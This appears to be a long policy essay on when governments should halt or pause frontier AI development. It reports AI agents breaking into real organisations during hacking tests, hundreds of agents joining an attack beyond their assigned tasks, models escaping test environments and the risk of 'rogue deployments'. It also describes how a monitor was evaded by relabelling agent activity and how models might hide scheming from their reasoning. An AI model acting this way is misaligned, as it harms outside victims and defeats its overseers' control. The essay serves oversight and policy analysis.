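OpenAI gave METR fairly good access and information for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to the scaffold, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public summary.

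Internal results are especially easy for developers to share in a form that nobody else can examine. For an earlier METR evaluation, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own, according to Charnock and colleagues. The statement could be true just because OpenAI's tests had missed the same things as METR's. A tester with full reports and transcripts could check whether that was the case.

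The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum of 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days.

### From sending queries to working inside the company

The simplest arrangement is black-box access, in which testers send the model requests and read its answers. They may also see its reasoning or switch off its classifiers. Charnock and colleagues think such access is enough to find obvious weaknesses but unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

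Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further on their own data. Extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The internal numbers include the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text, so a tester can read the chance of a harmful one-word answer directly. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out such an answer if it occurs once in 10,000 attempts. Reading the probabilities doesn't work for a long hacking task, because the model can reach the same harm by too many different routes.

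White-box access lets testers inspect and change everything inside the model. This gives them the best chance of finding an ability that the model is hiding, but it also makes the developer's secrets easier to steal. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels, each with a matching amount of information and time. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large jumps in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the test result. A halt order is clearly such a decision, so by their standard it calls for the white-box level, which no outsider had yet received. They believe developers could safely offer the grey-box level now.

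At any of these levels, a government learns little about how the company uses its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its senior safety staff's. The evaluators could test the systems that monitor AI agents, observe training as it happens, and interview employees.

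In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one software setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitors missed it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A government tester could have sent the model any number of requests without finding the flaw, because it was in the monitoring system.

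After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact almost any non-public information from their report. In October, staff from both organisations spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, METR reported.

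Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make them look bad. The paper compares this arrangement to American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident government inspectors. Those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas evaluators at an AI company are there only with the company's permission.

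Under the paper's starting arrangement, evaluators can take serious concerns no further than the company's board or a similar body. The paper recommends letting evaluators take unresolved concerns to a government later, but predicts that this will be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary. Until then, an evaluator could find good grounds for a halt and have no agreed way to tell anyone who could order one, apart from whistleblowing.

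### Which claims outsiders could check

The claims in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra have very different kinds of support. AISI independently tested whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, and OpenAI reported AISI's findings in the card. The card gave a figure of 12%, but AISI's own report later gave 29.2%. Readers could see the mismatch only because AISI published that report.

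The card's most reassuring comparison, OpenAI's replay of its employees' past coding tasks, is harder to check. The test has the advantage of using real work, but an outsider can't repeat it without the tasks and the monitor that judged them, which both belong to OpenAI.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also combines the tester's own findings with information from the developer. METR detected the cheating on its own, but its more reassuring conclusions relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and reports of misconduct. A government therefore could not cite those conclusions as fully independent evidence.

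Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk. It also reports no new worrying alignment properties. Outsiders can check the capability claim by giving both models the same tasks. To check the risk rating, which is a judgement, they would need to see the evidence and reasoning behind it.

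Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in a risk report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The two ratings may not cover quite the same risk, but a regulator should still hesitate to treat "very low" as a measurement.

METR has examined some of these judgements using material that Anthropic did not publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, although the claim might still have been true.

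Readers can't make the same comparison with recent American government tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that nobody published.

### The testers' money and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart, the Associated Press reported in November. Transformer had reported in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Either way, CAISI is small for its job. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure with 3 million hacking runs would cost $30 million at AISI's average cost per run, which is three years of CAISI's budget. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

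CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In early November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

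In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued internally. The White House had still not published its own testing framework when CBS News checked in September, and five months after the June instruction the reports had not resumed. Agencies have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. But a company ordered to stop because of a secret test would find it hard to answer the evidence, as Anthropic did in June.

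CAISI's independence from the White House is in doubt too. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and some critics feared this could lead to altered or muted findings, according to the Associated Press. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the government suspended it, but that the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

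AISI has more money and a better publication record, but it mostly tests American models. For a time, the Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release. Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in December, suggest that its work with OpenAI had continued. Britain's access still depends on the consent of American companies and, it seems, on the goodwill of the American government.

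Using testers who don't need developers' money might help. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's standards for testing AI. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements also restrict outside work, which would make them more independent of AI companies, though they would still need the companies to hand over the models.

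### Do developers test better?

Developers can reasonably argue that their own tests are better than a government's. They know what the model trained on, can test versions from throughout its development, and have months of records of employees using it. They can also give it the best scaffold they have and as much computing power as they can afford.

Some problems may be visible only to someone with this access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain that a model can start to scheme during training and then learn to keep the signs out of its written reasoning. A government that receives only the finished model would see nothing wrong, but the developer could compare it with earlier versions.

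Developers can miss problems in their own systems. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a version of a model called Hacker-Opus, even though the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. One person from METR found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks. Anthropic's engineers knew the systems much better, but someone whose only job is to break a system may notice what its builders take for granted. Government testers can also bring classified knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers that no company has.

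The developer's knowledge is a stronger reason to let outsiders use that knowledge than to trust the developer to test alone. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators could start by writing tests for the developer to run on its own training versions. That would protect more of the company's secrets, but a government would have to trust the company to run the tests properly.

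### The developer's own result as evidence

A developer that reports that its own model is dangerous will have trouble denying this later. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities critical, so it could hardly argue in court that the model was bad at hacking. Courts also often give extra weight to statements that damage the person making them.

OpenAI could still contest a halt order. It could accept the finding but argue that its safeguards contained the danger, which is how it justified releasing the model. It could also point out that some of its figures were deliberately cautious, such as the biology scores that counted refusals as successes. Customers pay for powerful models, so a company doesn't always harm itself by announcing that its model is powerful. Admitting that its safeguards had failed would be more clearly against its interests.

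Favourable results are weaker evidence, because a company that found something bad might not publish it. Suppose developers test 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Their tests detect 16 of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 4 of the 80 safe ones. The table below compares developers who publish every bad result with developers who publish half of them and report the other flagged models as safe.

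| | All bad results published | Half published |
|---|---|---|
| Models reported as dangerous | 20 | 10 |
| Of these, really dangerous | 16 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
| Models reported as safe | 80 | 90 |
| Of these, really dangerous | 4 (5%) | 12 (13%) |

In this example, when developers hide some alarms, a published bad result is just as reliable, but an all-clear is almost three times as likely to be wrong. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever developers hide true and false alarms equally often. A government can therefore act on a bad result without knowing how honest the developer is, but it needs to know this before relying on an all-clear.

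Caution is warranted even when a developer is honest. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it revised a past rating for chemical and biological risks as a result. The earlier rating could have been sincere. That same month, thezvi observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. METR reviewed two sections that autumn, after publication.

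### Would a power to halt make developers less candid?

A company that could lose its main product by reporting a bad result has a reason not to report it. It also has a reason not to look hard for one, which may be worse, because then nobody learns about the danger. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think legal and reputational risks could also discourage the companies that now let evaluators in voluntarily, while companies that refuse face no such risks. They also note that a developer free to choose the timing might invite evaluators only when it expects a good result.

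No one seems to have measured this effect. The evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring, because developers kept disclosing embarrassing facts after the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during tests and later disclosed the gap in its classifiers. OpenAI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities in September.

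The later disclosures are only weak evidence of how a permanent power to order halts would affect what companies disclose. The June order is said to have followed a report from Amazon, so it did not punish Anthropic for its own candour. When companies made the later disclosures, no law made a halt a likely result. Outsiders also can't tell how many results companies withheld.

A halt power could be worth having even if it made developers less candid. In the example above, full candour reveals 16 dangerous models, but without a halt power the government must rely on developers to hold them back. If a halt power cut disclosure by half, the government would learn of only 8 but could stop all 8. The power would prevent more dangerous releases than the voluntary system if developers would otherwise have held back fewer than 8 of the 16. It would also stop two safe models, and the public would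 get no warning about the 8 dangerous models that developers hid.

A government could reduce the damage by penalizing developers more for hiding problems than for reporting them. For example, a developer that reported a problem might face a short halt while it fixed the fault, and one that hid it might face a long halt and a large fine. In October, Trump's Super Intelligence Force said developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters. But the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it is unclear how it could punish a developer that failed to report one.

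Penalties for concealment also work only if someone might discover what the company hid. Embedded evaluators would help because they could compare the company's public claims with its internal records. They would be even more useful if the company could not end their access because of what they found.

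## Whether a finding about one model can bind every developer

An industry-wide pause would stop even companies whose models nobody had examined. If testers had all the access they wanted and proved that one company's model was dangerous, the government would still need a reason to think the finding mattered for those other companies.

Supporters of a pause can offer three reasons for applying a finding about one model to every developer. Rivals may soon have the same ability. Every frontier model may share the flaw, because companies build them in similar ways. Stopping only one company may also give the lead to another, which would then create the same danger.

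### How quickly rivals catch up

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had led it, for a median of about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure includes cases where a company's new model overtook its own earlier one, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

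A more useful measure is how long each company took to match a score another had already reached. The table compares the Epoch AI scores of four models from 2026 with those of earlier models that scored slightly higher.

| Model | Released | Score | Earlier model with a slightly higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 (161.3) | 7 weeks |
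| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 (154.7) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 (153.4) | 7 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta (xAI) | 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.0) | 8 months |

The margins of error are several points wide, so these gaps are rough estimates. Still, "soon" seems to mean weeks for Anthropic and most of a year for xAI, and an industry-wide pause would bind both.

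Other estimates cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking and found a gap of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability.

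Release dates can also make rivals look further behind than they are. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public. A government that halts one model can't tell from public scores whether a rival already has an equally capable one in-house.

If the closest rival is seven weeks behind, there would be time to test its next model for 30 days, with 19 days to spare.

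### What an average hides about one danger

A government would order a halt over a particular danger, such as hacking, and companies whose models have similar general ability can differ widely on that danger. Using a separate index for hacking, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

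The difference is larger on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark made by the security company Irregular. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and its Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, while Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Yet Muse Spark was less than four points behind Opus 4.8 on the general index, or about two months at the pace implied by Epoch's open-weight estimate. An order binding every company near the general frontier would have stopped Meta over an ability its model did not show on this test. Meta reported its own score, so a regulator would want to repeat the test.

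Rivals sometimes match a model's dangerous ability within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the hacking test The Last Ones, after Mythos Preview. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, The Decoder reported. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so they can't be used to predict how quickly rivals would catch up on biological weapons.

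The argument that rivals will catch up is weakest when a test finds a tendency rather than an ability. Abilities spread because customers pay for them and every company tries to build them, but no company is trying to build a model that attacks strangers without being asked. A rival could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability without its tendency to attack, so a finding about that tendency applies to other companies' models only if they share its cause.

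### Did the 2026 incidents have a common cause?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within nine days of each other that their agents had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern". By October, the news site CyberScoop had written that several frontier companies reported models escaping their test environments that summer, according to The Vanguard USA. Incidents at several companies are less likely to be a coincidence, but the tests, rather than the models, could be the common cause.

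Anthropic's incidents seem to have resulted largely from a problem with the tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which it began because of OpenAI's disclosure. In six runs, a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left their environments online.

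The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it had worked out that its target was real. If every frontier model shared one flaw, three models from the same company would probably behave more alike. But there were only six runs, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

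Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an obvious interest in that reading, but it also admits that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of ideal, regardless of how the model interpreted its surroundings.

OpenAI's incident is harder to blame on the set-up. Its agents broke out of an environment meant to be sealed, whereas Anthropic's went through an open path. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The test still contributed, because its designers had accidentally given many of the agents an impossible task.

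In five of Anthropic's six runs and many of OpenAI's, the agents looked elsewhere after failing to reach their goal in the intended way. GPT-6 Astra also attacked outside targets in AISI's simulations when the challenge was hard and earlier attempts had failed. Companies train models to finish tasks, and a model that is very good at this may try to get around any obstacle, including one put there on purpose. That is a plausible shared flaw, but nobody has shown that it explains all these cases.

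A mistake by a shared contractor could also cause incidents at several companies, even if their models are otherwise unrelated. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved test environments supplied by Irregular, whose tests other developers use too. Epoch AI lists results on Irregular's benchmark from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Such a mistake would be a good reason to stop all tests in the contractor's environments until someone had checked them. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

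The US government has also focused its response on how companies run their tests. On 16 October, CAISSI and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and managing such incidents, The Vanguard USA reported. The practices apply to the whole industry but do not pause its work. The agencies advise companies to restrict agents' network access, test the controls before relying on them, and resume testing or training only once senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

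The best evidence that several companies' models share a problem comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI separately. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. A plausible risk of a minimal deployment is a weak basis for a halt, but the finding does not depend on extrapolating from one company to the others.

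After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. One question is whether the behaviour comes from particular training runs. If it came from a single run at OpenAI, OpenAI would need to fix that model, but if it came from a method every company uses, all of them may need to stop using it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

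Testing a second company's model could teach a government a lot. Suppose officials have found a flaw in one company's model and think there is a 50% chance that it comes from a shared method, in which case every company has it. Otherwise, each rival has a 10% chance of having it independently. Any given rival then has a 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1), or 55%, chance of having the flaw. If a reliable test finds it in a second company's model, the chance for a third company rises to about 92%, but if the second model is clean, it falls to 10%. The starting numbers are invented, but the example shows why a government should be reluctant to bind every company after testing only one.

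### What it would take to ground everything

Aviation regulators faced a similar choice in 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Regulators grounded the MAX but let older 737s, which did not have MCAS, keep flying.

The regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, long before investigators had finished their work, partly because the two flights looked alike. A pause campaigner can fairly cite this as a case of regulators acting on a resemblance before they had a full explanation. But both aircraft were of the same type, and the regulators grounded only that type.

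To justify grounding every frontier model, a defect would have to meet much stricter conditions:

- It comes from something all the models have, such as a common training method, and not from the test environment or one company's choices.
- It appears in several companies' models when testers put them through the same properly isolated test.
- It remains dangerous with the companies' normal safeguards in place.
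- Nobody can quickly tell which models are free of it or repair the others.

The last condition matters most, because if testers can identify the safe models, there is little reason to include them in a pause. On 11 September 2001, the United States ordered almost all civilian aircraft in its airspace to land because hijackers might have been aboard any of them, and nobody could tell which. Airlines began flying again within days, under tighter security.

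AI models from different companies probably have more in common than aircraft from different manufacturers, because the companies train them in broadly similar ways. A defect shared by all of them is therefore more plausible than it was for aircraft in 2019. The public evidence from 2026 doesn't establish that such a defect exists. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, and one of Anthropic's models stopped without being told to. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did, although outsiders would need to test that claim.

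### Handing the lead to a rival

A government that stops only one company might stop the most careful one and leave the least careful one in the lead. The June suspension, for example, bound Anthropic but not its competitors. A campaigner can use this risk to argue for pausing every developer, even if the rivals' current models are harmless.

Halting one developer may hand the lead to a rival, but that is dangerous only if the rival will also build something dangerous. If the rival's next model would be safe, the halt rewards the safer company, which seems like a good result. The race argument for pausing everyone therefore depends on rivals catching up in the same dangerous ability, sharing the same flaw, or being careless in some other way. It makes those possibilities more urgent but isn't separate evidence for them.

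The race argument helps explain why companies might accept a general order more readily than one aimed only at them. A company that wants to slow down may be afraid to do so alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, within nine hours on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. David Sacks replied by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If the two companies would rather wait for a rule that binds their competitors, they may be seeking the regulatory capture Sacks suspects, or they may just not want to lose ground by going first.

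The same argument applies across borders, because stopping every American company may eventually give a Chinese company the lead. A campaigner who relies on this argument therefore needs a plan for China, because otherwise it counts against an American pause too.

### Developers abroad

Foreign developers limit what a government can do about an American or British test result, although they don't make the result less true. For example, an order to American companies would not withdraw GLM-5.3, from the foreign developer Z.ai. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch also found that the model could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

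How much this reduces the value of a pause depends on the pause's drawbacks, but a government can at least test foreign models. It can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. In that respect, AISI can examine GLM-5.2 more freely than it can OpenAI's models.

Controlling chips might let governments influence developers abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to certify countries' rules for frontier AI. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which is too slow for a response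 to one test result.

Controls on chips may also restrain trailing developers less than leading ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about the same on the general index as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took about one-seventh as much computing as training GPT-5, although it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. On these estimates, both models would fall below the 10^26 operations that Belfield describes as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, so a rule based only on that threshold would have missed them both.

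### Unfairness to the untested developer

An untested company can reasonably complain that it would lose its business because of somebody else's model. It may have spent heavily on safety, yet a general order would treat it the same as the company whose model caused the alarm. Companies that expect to be stopped regardless of their precautions have less commercial reason to be careful.

A rule that stops only models with bad test results gives companies a reason to refuse voluntary tests. An industry-wide pause would remove that reason, but so would requiring every comparable model to be tested before release.

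Under the second rule, the finding about one model means that other companies must take the same test, and each can resume releases when it passes. This is much fairer than a pause that no company can end on its own. The American aviation regulator did something similar in 2018, after an engine failure killed a passenger on a Southwest Airlines flight. It told airlines to inspect the fan blades on the most heavily used engines of the same type within 20 days, rather than grounding every aircraft that had one.

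### Testing every comparable model

The regulator would first have to decide which models are comparable. The general index is a poor guide, because Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 scored close together on it but were far apart in hacking ability. It would be better to screen models with a cheap test for the specific danger, then give the full test to any that score high. For a tendency such as attacking outside targets, the regulator would have to test every frontier model, because a model that scores low on ability could still have the tendency.

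The computing for these tests would cost little. A long run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI. Ten such runs on each of six models, one per company, would therefore cost about $5,100, though newer models may cost more. Trained staff and access to the models would be harder to get. If each model took 30 days and the testers could handle only two at a time, testing all six would take three months, and the last companies in the queue would face something close to a pause. The regulator could shorten the wait by starting with the models nearest to release.

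Belfield's version of this remedy lets a regulator do more than approve or refuse a model's release. If independent tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing release. A company whose model had the flaw would then know what it had to fix.

Testing before release would not prevent incidents inside a company, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. If investigators traced the behaviour in that incident to a training method that every company uses, it would make sense to stop them all from using it, and an order covering only new releases would be too narrow.

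If a government ordered rushed hacking tests of six companies' models, it would repeat the conditions that led to the July incident and could cause another. It should have someone independent check that the test environments are sealed before any model runs.

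## The costs of a mistaken pause and of a missed danger

Even after testing every comparable model, a government may not be sure that the danger is real. It could pause the industry over a danger that is absent or minor, or fail to act on a serious one because the evidence looked too weak. The amount of evidence it needs depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### When a pause is worth ordering

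The decision depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the danger is real, given what the testers found.
- L is the harm to expect if the danger is real and the government does nothing.
- e is the share of that harm that a pause would prevent.
- C is the cost of the pause, which people pay whether or not the danger is real.

If the government does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it orders a pause, the public pays C and still faces whatever harm the pause doesn't prevent, so the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. The pause is the better choice when

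C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p × e × L > C.

Dividing by eL gives the threshold, the lowest probability at which a pause is worth its cost:

p* = C/(eL)

An example with invented numbers shows how a test result enters the rule. Suppose 5% of frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. (Nobody knows these rates for real tests.) Out of 10,000 models, the results would be:

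| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 475 | 39% |
| Cleared | 200 | 9,025 | 2% |

A positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 39%, so most flagged models are safe. A negative result lowers the probability only from 5% to about 2%, because the test misses 40% of dangerous models.

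Suppose that a pause costs 20 and the harm would be 400, in billions of dollars or any other unit. If the pause would prevent half the harm, p* is 20/(0.5 × 400), or 10%, so a 39% chance of danger justifies it. If the pause would prevent only a tenth of the harm, p* is 50%, and a 39% chance doesn't justify it. At a 39% chance, the pause breaks even if it would prevent about 13% of the harm.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. Someone who thought 1% of models were dangerous would put the chance that this one is dangerous at about 11% after the same positive result, while someone who started at 20% would put it at 75%. A pause campaigner and an opponent could therefore agree about how good a test is and still disagree about whether to pause.

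For an industry-wide pause, the government would also have to allow for the chance that other developers' models are safe, which lowers p.

### What a pause would cost

A pause on new releases leaves existing products on sale, whereas a shutdown takes them away from customers. Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, a shutdown would cost the company about $1.3 billion in revenue a week.

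A pause on new releases would cost Anthropic only some of its growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts that growth at 45% over the third quarter. If growth continued at that rate and all of it depended on new models, a six-month release pause would hold revenue at $17 billion a quarter and cost Anthropic about $26 billion. A six-month shutdown would cost it about $60 billion. The $26 billion estimate is probably too high, because customers keep finding new uses for old models.

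Even 45% was a slowdown by Anthropic's standards, and thezvi attributed it partly to models that compared badly with rivals'. This suggests Anthropic's revenue depends on how good its models are compared with its competitors', not just on how new they are. A halt that bound only Anthropic would let competitors overtake it, but an industry-wide pause would leave companies in roughly the same positions relative to each other, so it could cost each company less.

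Developers would also still have large bills to pay during a pause. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers of computing, about $3.1 billion a month from December. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $10 billion on infrastructure and computing in the third quarter and has promised to spend nearly $900 billion by 2045. If only training were paused, it could use the idle computers to serve customers or study safety, but in a shutdown it would still owe much of the money and have no revenue. thezvi counted $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so Anthropic could probably survive a shutdown of a few months, but a smaller developer might not.

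C differs from lost revenue. If a hospital pays $1 million for a service worth $3 million to it, a shutdown costs the hospital $2 million, because it loses the service but keeps the fee. The developer loses the fee but saves the cost of providing the service. A proper estimate would add up such losses across all users, and no one seems to have published one.

A pause can do harm that continues after it ends. After the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic warned investors that similar government action could do "significant reputational harm" regardless of the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus lists almost everything that could go wrong, so the warning doesn't prove that customers left. But a company that has lost access to a model overnight has good reason to keep a second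 supplier, or to hesitate before building anything important on AI.

A pause can also delay defensive work, depending on how officials write it. In September, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research systems and found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on systems with popular web software. The Brotli project has since released a fix. OpenAI did this work while its training was paused, so a training pause need not stop defensive work. A ban on running the models would have stopped the work unless the order exempted security testing.

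The largest claims about C concern medicine. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If cures would prevent a third of those deaths, and a six-month pause delayed those cures by six months, about 10 million more people would die.

That calculation assumes that every cure would arrive six months late, although clinical trials take years and researchers could keep using existing models. It also assumes that AI will soon be powerful enough to transform medicine. Anyone who accepts this should expect the same AI to be able to do much more harm, which makes L larger too. Amodei accepts both points and still wants to slow down.

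The harm from falling behind foreign developers probably grows unevenly as a pause gets longer. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. On this view, a pause shorter than the lead does fairly little harm of this kind, while a longer one gives up the lead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

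A false alarm would also make the next warning less credible. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. The officials' fear was reasonable, but they would have found it harder to win the public's trust a year later. An AI institute that paused the industry because of a misconfigured test would have the same problem, and people might then ignore a correct warning.

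### The pauses developers chose in 2026

The best evidence of the losses a pause causes comes from the developers, who stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026 without shutting down completely.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause in the company's own training. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that research and customer products otherwise continued.

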